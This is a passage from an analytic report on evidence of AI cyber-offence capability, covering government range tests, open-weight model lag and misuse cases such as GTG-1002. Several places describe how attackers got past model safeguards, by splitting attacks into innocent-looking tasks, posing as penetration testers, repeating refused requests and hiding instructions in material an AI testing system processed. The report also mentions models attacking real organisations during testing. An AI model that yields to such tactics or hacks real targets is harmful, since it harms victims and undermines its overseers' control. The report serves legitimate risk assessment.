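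The later stages of the attack are missing as well. The run ended once a model obtained one administrator's credentials, so it did not have to find valuable data, take it out unnoticed or keep its access for weeks.

The defences were also incomplete. UK AISI switched off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored credentials, because they did not work well in its simulation. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the systems had no patches from September 2026 or later, while the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra ran from 10 to 13 November. A company that installed every update within days would have been better protected.

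The most serious omission is a security team. Zero Energy had automated protection, but no person or AI to investigate an alarm and remove the intruder, so a model could act conspicuously for 15 hours without anyone responding. This omission probably matters a great deal for predicting attacks on a bank with a good team on duty all night, since Irregular found that Astra had not improved at evasion. It may matter much less for an ordinary company. Intruders at Mandiant's customers in 2025 went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, so a 15-hour attack would often be over long before anyone looked.

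Zero Energy is also smaller and tidier than most real networks, with no cloud services, employees or forgotten old machines. Having no employees or old machines removes some of an intruder's best opportunities, but the small size leaves less to search. It is therefore hard to say whether a comparable real company would be easier or harder to attack.

Peter Haigh of the NCSC wrote that the results "should not be read as proof" that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and that they provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees, he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* adds that he thought the simulated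 network might be more secure than many live ones. These judgements are consistent, because the average company is a much easier target than the best-defended one.

UK AISI says the results support one branch of OpenAI's Critical definition, in which a model devises and executes "end-to-end novel strategies" against hardened targets from a high-level goal. The goal was high-level, and the experimental work fits "novel" well. "End-to-end" fits less well because the runs included neither a break-in from outside nor a theft. Whether the target was "hardened" depends on whether the term requires someone to be watching the network. The result matches High more easily if this network counts as "reasonably hardened", which seems fair, but the "end-to-end" problem remains there too.

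This ambiguity may explain why Irregular and UK AISI seem to disagree about GPT-6 Astra. Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets, while UK AISI saw the model succeed in all eleven runs against a network it calls hardened. A single well-made product may give an attacker very little to exploit. In a network, even a carefully designed one, dozens of sound products depend on one another, and an attacker can look for mistakes in how they are set up to work together.

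### When a score is too low

The limits described so far mostly make a model look more dangerous than it would be in practice, but testers can also miss some of its abilities. UK AISI calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". Better scaffolding (the software that lets a model run commands and keep track of its work), a larger budget or human guidance could each improve the results.

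GPT-5.6 Sol's zero on Zero Energy likewise shows only that it failed under the conditions tested. It might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. A developer would make a bigger mistake by treating that zero as proof of safety than by treating Astra's 12 successes as proof of danger, because a success at least shows the model doing the task, while a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find a way to get the model to do it.

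Isolation can also lower scores, because a model in an offline range cannot look up documentation or download tools as a real attacker can. Testers still have good reason to keep ranges offline. Models tried to compromise real people and organisations during tests in July 2026, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

Developers test a model's safeguards separately. OpenAI tried to trick its models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% still matters if an attacker can keep trying. If the attempts were independent, eight of them would give him about an even chance of at least one success. The real odds are probably lower, because a model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse it again, and monitoring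 may catch a persistent user first.

### How soon open-weight models catch up

Refusals and monitoring offer little protection once a model's weights are public, so UK AISI measures how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. It met little resistance when testing the open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

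On UK AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the leading closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The gap was wider on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that had never been among the leaders in cyber. UK AISI puts the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

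UK AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has many of them and only a few ranges. When a model stalls in a range, it is also unclear whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. Better scaffolding could fix the second problem, but UK AISI did not try to optimise scaffolding for the open-weight models, so their true lag may be somewhat shorter.

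The open-weight models were also cheaper at their developers' advertised prices. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run, but this helps only if V4-Pro sometimes succeeds, and it was far from finishing the range.

The estimate of 4 to 7 months excludes Moonshot's Kimi K3, because UK AISI was waiting for the release of the model's weights before testing it on the same basis. In the joint assessment of July 2026, Kimi K3 completed the range The Last Ones once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first completed it. This gap is a crude measure of the lag, because Kimi K3 succeeded less often than Mythos Preview and the dates are those of test reports, not model releases.

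Haigh cites a lag of 4 to 6 months and expects open-weight models with abilities like Astra's during 2027. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, so UK AISI's slightly wider range would give a date between March and June 2027. Both estimates are extrapolations, and UK AISI warned that it could not predict from its measurements whether open-weight developers would reproduce the unusually large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Astra is a further jump beyond those. If the estimates are roughly right, any protection that depends on OpenAI's refusals and user vetting would last about half a year from Astra's release.

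### People with and without a model

To measure uplift, researchers would recruit participants of similar skill, give a randomly chosen half access to the model, and assign everyone the same tasks. Both groups need access to the internet and ordinary hacking tools.

Suppose 40 beginners take part, and 9 of the 20 with the model get into a practice network, compared with 3 of the 20 without it. The model appears to triple the success rate. But if it made no difference, chance would still produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. To be confident, the researchers would need more people, and each person might need several days. They would also have to repeat the trial for people at other skill levels.

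A trial of this kind would be the most direct evidence for Google DeepMind's original enablement level, which concerned an amateur carrying out sophisticated attacks, or for the European Code's wording about lower barriers to entry. None of the tests described above provides this evidence. UK AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker in Zero Energy. The phishing experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite compares an automated tool's messages with those of human experts, not what the same people could do with and without the tool.

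Participants also differ from criminals in ways that are hard to correct for. They have less to gain, do not risk prison, and stop when the trial ends. A gang that spends six months learning to work with a model may get far more help from it than a volunteer does in a weekend.

Tests of autonomy can provide some evidence of uplift when a model needs very little from its user. In Zero Energy, the testers supplied only an objective, which a beginner could have typed. If that beginner could not have taken over the network with freely available tools, nearly all of the success would count as uplift. The beginner would still need a model without safeguards, working scaffolding and a foothold in the network, and only a trial with real beginners would show how many get that far.

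## Published reports of single misuse cases

Since 2025, criminals and spies have bypassed the safeguards of commercial AI models and used the models against real organisations. Anthropic's report on a September 2025 espionage campaign is the best-known public account of such misuse, and the most disputed.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Anthropic's Claude model against roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A "handful" of the intrusions succeeded. The company spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities.

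The attackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write programs and run commands. They built a framework around it that divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave these to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the framework kept track of the whole attack, so Claude could do its part without being told the purpose. The attackers also claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. The deception worked until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

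A person chose each target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for a weakness and wrote an exploit, and a person reviewed its findings before allowing it to attack. Once inside, Claude collected credentials and worked out which systems they gave access to. A person had to approve using them to move further into the network, and at the end a person decided which data to take and keep. In a shorter summary of the case, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign.

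Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. It doesn't give the calculation or the unit it counted. If the unit is time, the estimate fits Anthropic's own examples poorly. In one, Claude spent two to six hours copying a database and sorting its contents by intelligence value, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes on review. The operator's share of the time would be between about 1% and 14%, compared with the 10 to 20% of total effort that Anthropic attributes to people. If the unit is decisions, people made most of the ones that changed the course of the attack. In the shorter summary, Anthropic applies the same percentage to the whole campaign, which would include choosing the targets and building the framework, both of which people did.

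A model can do 90% of the work in a campaign and still do some of it badly. Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. For example, it claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it reported. A beginner would soon notice that a password fails, but might not recognise that a supposedly secret document was public. The campaign is therefore poor evidence that Claude would have helped a beginner as much. Anthropic suggests that less experienced groups can now "potentially" carry out large attacks of this kind, but it describes GTG-1002 as well resourced and professionally coordinated.

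The breached organisations included major technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic does not describe the defences that Claude overcame, so it is unclear whether these targets were well defended, since even a famous company can have a badly configured server. It is also unclear why most attempts failed. The defences may have held, or Anthropic may have banned the accounts first.

### Corrections and objections

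Anthropic corrected its summary the day after publishing it. The original said that Claude made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack, and Anthropic changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second. LexisNexis (2025) had already repeated the wrong figure. The mistake matters because Anthropic treats the pace as proof that the model was working by itself. A person couldn't type several requests per second, but a simple script could send them that fast, so the pace is evidence of automation but little evidence of how much of the judgement was Claude's.

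Outside security researchers objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as file hashes and internet addresses, that let others check or detect an attack. Without them, a company that suspected GTG-1002 had attacked it could not search its records for the group, and researchers who track Chinese hackers could not compare the campaign with ones they already knew. Anthropic had shared information privately with affected organisations, authorities and industry partners, so some of them may have been able to check its account, but readers of the published report could not.

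Critics also pointed out that the attackers used common tools. Anthropic agrees that they relied "overwhelmingly on open source penetration testing tools", and The Hacker News reported that there was no evidence of custom malware. The critics concluded that existing defences should catch such attacks, while Anthropic concluded that attackers' capability now comes from combining ordinary tools, which many more groups could learn to do.

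Both could be right, and which point matters depends on the threshold. The common tools count against any claim that Claude met the part of OpenAI's Critical definition that requires novel strategies. They are irrelevant to Google DeepMind's 2024 autonomy level, which required full automation but not novelty. The human approvals count against any claim that Claude reached that level.

MITRE has since added the campaign to ATT&CK, with 26 entries for techniques and their subtypes. Every entry cites only Anthropic's report, so the catalogue doesn't independently confirm the account. MITRE describes the group as having a "likely China nexus", which is more cautious than Anthropic's high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it.

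Anthropic has responded to the first objection in its later work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes indicators of compromise for several new cases. The company also changed its detection systems after studying 832 accounts it had banned.

### Extortion and ransomware in 2025

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), published three months before the company disclosed GTG-1002, describes a large extortion campaign against 17 organisations by an actor Anthropic calls GTG-2002. Jackson and colleagues cite this campaign. The attacker also used Claude Code, but Anthropic says that people directed the work much more closely than in the later espionage campaign.

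The intrusions began with compromised VPNs, which let remote staff connect to an organisation's network, so the case is weak evidence about whether Claude could have broken in. It is better evidence of throughput uplift, because the attacker could search many victims' data without a team to read it.

Anthropic's August 2025 report also describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. This is closer to capability uplift than anything in the GTG-1002 case, because Claude seems to have supplied a skill that its user lacked. But criminals could already buy or copy ransomware from one another, so the seller might have entered the same business without Claude. The harm is also uncertain, since each buyer still had to get into a victim's network.

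### Malware that calls a language model

In these cases the attackers used a model to prepare or run an attack from outside. Some malware instead contacts a model while running on the victim's computer. In July 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, reported a program called LAMEHUG that attackers had emailed to Ukrainian officials. It used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba to write commands for collecting system information and finding documents. CERT-UA linked the program, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a Russian state hacking group.

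A competent programmer could have written those commands in advance, so the model gave the attackers no ability they lacked. Using the model may have made the malware harder to recognise, because the commands were not stored in the file. In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence group said the same malware was the first it had seen query a language model in live operations. The group also described PROMPTFLUX, an unfinished program that prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code to avoid detection. Google had no evidence that PROMPTFLUX could compromise a victim.

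The security company ESET announced PromptLock in August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware, while noting that it looked like a proof of concept. Researchers at New York University then identified it as a prototype they had built for a study, so it was not a misuse case. According to Piracy Monitor's *Anthropic AI attacked by autonomous AI platform*, the prototype, which its makers called Ransomware 3.0, used about 23,000 tokens per complete attack, or roughly $0.70 at commercial prices.

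PromptLock was a prototype with no criminal behind it and no victims. ESET had the file, and the file could do what ESET described, but this did not show that anyone had used it in an attack. The prototype is still evidence about capability, as a laboratory test is. The $0.70 covers only the model's share of the work, and a criminal would also need a way into the victim's network and a way to collect the ransom.

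### Anthropic's cases of 2026

Anthropic published its next large set of cases on 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The cases cover activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones.

The attackers in the cyber cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and cites safeguards that greatly limit Mythos's usefulness to attackers. Anthropic may also have missed some abuse.

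The company does not say which versions of Haiku, Sonnet and Opus the attackers used. Opus versions have very different abilities, so a reader cannot match any of these thefts with a test result, such as UK AISI's for Opus 4.5.

The clearest examples of autonomy come from GTG-50014, Anthropic's label for suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. The affiliates searched public software for passwords and access keys that developers had left in it by mistake. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps for this purpose.

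Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of this work. In a separate intrusion, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

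The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. They also claimed that they could control car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but Anthropic does not confirm this.

These thefts resemble the automated attacks on easy victims in Google DeepMind's 2024 autonomy level, but people still chose the targets and handled the extortion, and some victims may have had good security apart from one leaked key. Because a stolen key lets an intruder log in without an exploit, the three-hour takeover is evidence of how fast the attackers could work inside a network with Claude's help, but not of whether Claude could break into one.

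#### A lone hacktivist

Anthropic's best evidence about an attacker working alone is the case of GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause). In the spring of 2026, the hacktivist used Claude against European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The stolen data included party donor and member records and a mailbox of 15,000 messages. The hacktivist combined the stolen data with data from older breaches and built a search engine that let anyone look up people affiliated with a political movement by name.

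Anthropic presents the case as a sign that AI turns low-level activists into serious threats. One person evidently did the work of several, but it is harder to tell how much the hacktivist could have done alone. The hacktivist's tools included a custom scanner for exposed access keys, and Anthropic does not say whether the hacktivist or Claude wrote most of it. If Claude did, the uplift was much larger than if it only saved a skilled programmer time.

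The hacktivist also exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, software that runs many websites. The exploit worked on at least four sites, and Claude helped develop and debug it in a single session. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude or the hacktivist found the flaw, so the case is evidence about Claude's ability to help write exploits, but not necessarily about its ability to discover vulnerabilities.

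#### An automated search for zero-days

The evidence about discovery is stronger in the case of GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators who targeted about fifty organisations. Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. CyberScoop summarised the case as an exploit foundry run by Chinese undergraduates, which makes the group sound more amateurish than it was.

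The group used Claude to examine the software inside security products and network appliances, the devices that manage and protect a company's connections. Claude reverse-engineered the software, identified possible flaws and wrote exploits for them. It tested the exploits on copies in the group's lab and revised them until they worked. The research continued while the operators were away. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group confirmed in its lab that a major security product had several previously unknown flaws.

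If Anthropic's account is accurate, this closely matches OpenAI's High clause on automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The flaws were relevant to real operations, because the group tried to exploit the same appliances on government networks. The clause sets no minimum number of vulnerabilities, so it would apply even if only three of the dozen findings were genuine. Arguing that Claude had reached Critical would be much harder, because that level requires zero-days in many hardened critical systems. Anthropic doesn't report how well defended the government networks were or whether the attempts on them succeeded.

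Two of Anthropic's statements about the victims are also hard to reconcile. Anthropic says that the group did its hands-on hacking only against victims in China, but also that the group retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Perhaps an automated workflow took those records, though Anthropic does not say so.

According to Anthropic, none of the operations in the report depended on an entirely novel technique. This is consistent with the zero-days, because an attacker can find a new flaw of a familiar type by familiar methods. The difference between a new flaw and a new technique matters for thresholds because an unknown flaw in a security product counts towards OpenAI's zero-day clause even if the method used to find it is decades old.

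#### Russian espionage

GTG-20006 was a skilled attacker that used Claude to work faster. Anthropic's findings are consistent with public reports linking it to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if one did, rewrote and retested the malware until it was no longer detected.

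This result is compatible with Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra was no better than its predecessor at evading detection, because the tasks are different. The group could test its malware in private as often as it liked, while an intruder on a monitored network risks being caught.

The group exported mail from at least eight organisations and stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Anthropic places the case in the middle of its range for autonomy because a person made each targeting decision. Anthropic says several of the most serious compromises came from operations that a human directed at every step. Such operations would fall outside the cyberattack clause in California's law.

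A Microsoft report supports part of Anthropic's account of the Russian campaign. The group compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and used this access to send malware to guests. Microsoft had described the method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic cites Microsoft's report for the method of theft and delivery but not for what Claude did, which is the part that matters for a capability threshold.

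#### Stolen access to models

The Russian-speaking criminals whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and asked for between $1.5 million and $2.5 million, then turned to AI companies. They hid instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system processed, and so obtained the vendor's keys to several developers' models. They attacked about thirty AI companies in four days using similar techniques. They said they wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to reach one failed.

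Stolen keys weaken safeguards that depend on knowing who the user is, because the attacker's requests appear to come from a legitimate customer. The hacktivist's campaign used stolen keys for a month, and one ShinyHunters attacker used a victim's key for about three weeks. These cases are good evidence that attackers can get access to released models with stolen keys. The failed search for an unreleased model is a mildly encouraging sign that developers protect such models well, but it is only one group's attempt.

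### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people, took some online services offline in late November 2026. The department's *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (2026), published on 27 November, described the cause only as "a cyber incident affecting our systems". The next day, DWP confirmed that the attack was deliberate and called it an attempt to gain unauthorised access, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026).

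Prime Minister Andy Burnham then told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI had been involved. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, reports that he first cited the speed and nature of the activity as a sign that the attackers had used AI tools, then confirmed in the same answer that the attack was "AI-enabled". Downing Street said that day only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools.

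Engadget later called the attack "an AI-powered hack", which is a stronger claim than Burnham's, because an attack could be AI-enabled if someone used a model to write one script. Officials have not said whether a model assisted human hackers or carried out the intrusion. ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) adds that nobody has disclosed how the attackers got in, who they were, or which agency concluded that they had used AI. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* warns against mistaking the government's assessment for a completed forensic finding.

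Speed alone is weak evidence of AI, since ordinary scanning programs also work much faster than people. Investigators might have seen more specific evidence, such as an intruder that read each error message and changed its next attempt within a second, but the government has not published any.

The known harm is mostly disruption. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) shut down some online services as a precaution, but regular payments continued. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reports that the department brought in 600 extra staff to answer telephones. The department's own update, *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*, reports no evidence of customer data loss, though the investigation was still active. It was issued after the online platform for Universal Credit (a benefit used by millions) had returned. The state pension and child maintenance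 platforms were back a week after the attack, according to LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP*.

AI involvement is plausible because many attackers were using AI by then. Britain's NCSC had reported a marked rise since September in attacks using agentic offensive frameworks, software that connects a model to hacking tools and lets the model plan its next step. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such frameworks at government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026).

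According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, attackers often run these frameworks on open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. They look for basic weaknesses such as leaked passwords and misconfigured systems. IBTimes UK reports the NCSC's view that the tools' only advantages over ordinary ones were speed, persistence and low cost. If the DWP attack was this type, a model well below High could have carried it out. The attack is therefore not evidence that any model has reached a higher level, even if Burnham was right about AI.

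### The cases against the thresholds

The table compares the cases with the elements of published thresholds. It leaves out the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face because OpenAI's models carried it out during a test and no malicious user directed them.

The ratings column is the least informative because a rating applies to a particular version of a model, and Anthropic names no versions in its accounts of GTG-1002 and the 2026 cases. Anthropic's framework also had no formal cyber threshold in 2025, so no Claude model could have crossed one that year. GTG-10007 best fits the wording of OpenAI's High level, and the ShinyHunters thefts come closest to Google DeepMind's 2024 autonomy level. No case clearly meets OpenAI's Critical definition.

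| Case | Attacker's skill | Target's defences | Autonomy | Novelty | Harm | Model and its cyber rating at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002, extortion (2025) | Unclear | Not described; VPNs already compromised | People directed the work closely | None reported | 17 organisations, demands of up to $500,000 | Claude; no formal threshold |
| Ransomware seller (2025) | Basic coding | No target in the seller's own work | Model wrote software | None reported | Unknown | Claude; no formal threshold |
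| LAMEHUG (2025) | Probably a state group | Ukrainian officials; defences not described | Model wrote simple commands | Malware called a model; commands ordinary | Extent unknown | Alibaba open-weight model; no known rating |
| PromptLock (2025) | University researchers | Test systems | Model ran the attack in a lab | New design for ransomware | None | OpenAI open-weight model; not rated High |
| GTG-1002, espionage (2025) | Professional, well resourced | Some high-value targets; defences not described | Most tactical work, with human approval at key steps | Common tools | A handful of intrusions | Claude, version unknown; no formal threshold |
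| GTG-20006, espionage (2026) | Professional, probably a state group | Government and defence bodies; defences not described | Automated workflows, with a person choosing targets | Familiar techniques | Mail from at least eight organisations, over 300,000 identity records | Haiku, Sonnet or Opus; rating not given |
| GTG-50014, ShinyHunters (2026) | Mixed | Often a leaked key or password | Nearly all the work in one theft | Familiar techniques | Over a terabyte from one victim; thousands of organisations' data from another | Haiku, Sonnet or Opus; rating not given |
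| GTG-10007, exploit research (2026) | Some security training | Security products and appliances, tested in a lab | Searched for flaws unattended | Several zero-days | Student and citizen records | Haiku, Sonnet or Opus; rating not given |
| GTG-50020, attacks on AI vendors (2026) | Experienced criminals | AI companies; defences not described | Some unsupervised exploitation | Familiar techniques | Stolen keys; about 26 gigabytes from an earlier victim | Haiku, Sonnet or Opus; rating not given |
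| GTG-50029, hacktivist (2026) | One person, skill unclear | Websites and political organisations; defences not described | Agents did much of the work | One undocumented WordPress flaw | At least 14 organisations, political data exposed | Haiku, Sonnet or Opus; rating not given |
| DWP (2026) | Unknown | Government department; defences not described | Unknown | Unknown | Services offline for days; no evidence of customer data loss | Unknown |

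## What aggregate records of misuse show

Anthropic picked the cases in its misuse reports because they were notable, so they are a poor guide to what attackers usually ask a model to do. A count of several hundred cases is a better guide, as long as readers know which cases the people counting could see.

### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators found the accounts. Anthropic banned other accounts for the same kind of abuse, but the paper includes only those with enough detail to classify. It probably leaves out, for example, someone who asked for one piece of malware and was banned the same day.

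The researchers summarized each account's activity and matched the techniques mentioned in the summary to ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 actions, which covered 482 techniques and subtypes and all 14 tactics in the version current at the time. Accounts averaged 16.7 actions, and the median account used 16 different techniques. Because these figures are so close, an "action" is probably one technique recorded once for one account. If so, a user who asked for one phishing email counts as much as one who asked for ten thousand, and the study measures the variety of misuse but not its volume.

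Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. The most common activity was writing malware (560 accounts, or 67.3%), and 64.7% of accounts asked for help hiding code or files from detection. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement. Attackers would want help with the most expensive work, so this pattern fits the estimates by Rodriguez and colleagues, in which weaponization was the largest expense.

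The 6.5% is weak evidence that Claude was bad at lateral movement. Anthropic may have banned many attackers before they got into a network. Others may have sold their malware without entering a network themselves, or used existing free tools for this step. UK AISI's ranges are a much better test because every model in them has to attempt lateral movement.

### Why the risk scores rose

The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up the threat the user poses, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so the score is zero whenever one factor is zero. Suppose a criminal builds working malware with Claude but has no known victim, and a reviewer rates the three parts at 0.8, 0.9 and 0. Multiplying gives zero, while adding with equal weights gives 57 out of 100. Anthropic wanted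 its staff to notice such a person before there was a victim.

Because the score is a sum, it does not estimate harm. Guru and colleagues say it does not predict whether an attack will succeed, so a developer could not use it in a risk model like SaferAI's. The study sorts scores into low, medium, high and critical tiers, but the top two are unrelated to OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds.

The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. A rise that large is very unlikely to be due to chance unless one half contained very few accounts. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of it. Claude also improved during the year, and attackers had time to learn how to use it, so both could have contributed. Only an improvement in Claude would bear directly on a capability threshold, but the study does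 not break down the accounts by model version, which would help distinguish these causes.

A higher share also does not necessarily mean more dangerous users. If the first half contained 300 accounts and the second half 180, with 100 in each at medium risk or higher, the share would rise from 33% to 56% even though the number of dangerous accounts stayed the same. Guru and colleagues conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing. That may well be true, but a share of selected accounts is not enough to establish it.

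The study reports smaller changes in what attackers asked for. Account discovery, or finding the valid accounts inside a network, rose 8.9% between the two halves, and phishing fell 8.6%. These are probably relative changes rather than percentage points, because Guru and colleagues describe them as changes in "occurrences", call the shift "subtle", and use "percentage points" only for the risk scores. For example, if 20% of accounts had used Claude for account discovery in the first half, a relative rise of 8.9% would bring the share to 21.8%, while a rise of 8.9 points would bring it to 28.9%.

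If the reported changes are relative, they are too small to support strong conclusions. If 100 accounts did something in one half-year and 109 did it in the next, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the figures compare raw totals, having 9% more accounts in the second half would produce the same rise without any change in behaviour.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, takes these changes as a sign that attackers are using AI deeper inside networks. The full study is more cautious in places. It reports that attackers used Claude mostly in the early stages of an attack and that this pattern "remained stable" over the year.

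Lateral movement was the study's best marker of a dangerous account. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because the researchers gave some of the highest weights to techniques used inside a network.

### What happens to thresholds about amateurs

The least skilled attackers in the study used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. Security teams have often treated the use of many different techniques as a sign of an experienced attacker. Guru and colleagues suggest that five years ago, using 16 techniques might have been a sign of a mature and well-funded group.

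This result makes it harder to check a threshold that depends on the attacker's skill, such as Google DeepMind's original enablement level, which concerned amateurs carrying out sophisticated attacks. To tell whether a real case meets that level, an investigator has to know what the attacker could do without the model. If beginners and experts now leave similar traces, investigators can infer less about that from the attack. Anthropic judged skill partly from what people did on its own services. It might therefore have recorded a beginner who got expert-looking work out of Claude as an expert, and the kind of case that best fits the threshold would appear not to fit it.

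The result does not show that amateurs have reached the level. Sixteen easy techniques may take less skill than three hard ones, and asking for help with a technique does not prove that it worked. There is also no earlier group for comparison. Beginners have long downloaded ready-made hacking kits that can each perform many techniques, so the least skilled might have scored well on this measure before they had Claude.

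Skill was also only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of its variation. The SaferAI group's simulated experts likewise found no consistent link between an attacker's skill and the benefit from AI. Both findings are reasons for a developer to define at least one threshold by the attack a model makes possible, regardless of who uses it.

Counting techniques also doesn't measure autonomy. GTG-1002, the study's highest-scored case at 100 out of 100, used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. ATT&CK had no entry for a model that runs a whole attack and chooses its own next step, and Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to add one. Until ATT&CK covers this behaviour, counts based on it can provide very little evidence about Google DeepMind's 2024 autonomy level or the autonomy in OpenAI's two levels.

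### What other records count

Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report counts incidents and confirmed breaches recorded by the company and its many contributors. Anthropic supplied 11 months of its own data for the 2026 edition, so where that edition repeats the findings of Anthropic's study, it does not independently confirm them.

OpenAI and Google publish periodic threat reports about abuse they detect on their services. The companies choose which operations to describe, so a rise from ten cases in one report to fifteen in the next could reflect more abuse, better detection or a longer report. The 12,000 attempts in Google's catalogue of misuse are also not comparable with Anthropic's 832 accounts, because one attacker can make hundreds of attempts from a single account.

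No developer can count people who run an open-weight model on their own machines. The NCSC has seen Russian hackers adapt and retrain such models, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. A developer with strict safeguards could therefore see abuse of its service fall while attackers' total use of AI rises.

Incident-response firms and government agencies start from the damage an attack caused, so their records can include attacks whether or not the attackers used AI, and whichever model they used. But they have difficulty recognising when AI was used, as with Mandiant's judgement about 2025. Public databases such as the AI Incident Database depend mainly on news coverage, and a single Anthropic publication can supply several entries at once, so growth in these databases is partly due to increased reporting.

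| Record | What it counts | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's study | Techniques that attackers used Claude for | 832 banned accounts with enough detail |
| Verizon's 2026 report | Incidents and breaches, plus Anthropic's findings on AI | Incidents from Verizon and its contributors; for the AI findings, Anthropic's banned accounts |
| OpenAI's and Google's threat reports | Operations the company chose to describe | None |
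| Mandiant's annual report | Features of intrusions, such as the way in | Intrusions that Mandiant investigated |
| AI Incident Database | Events involving AI that became public | None |
| NCSC's annual review | Incidents that needed its support | Reports made to the NCSC |
| UK government's breaches survey | Organisations that noticed a breach or attack | Organisations surveyed |

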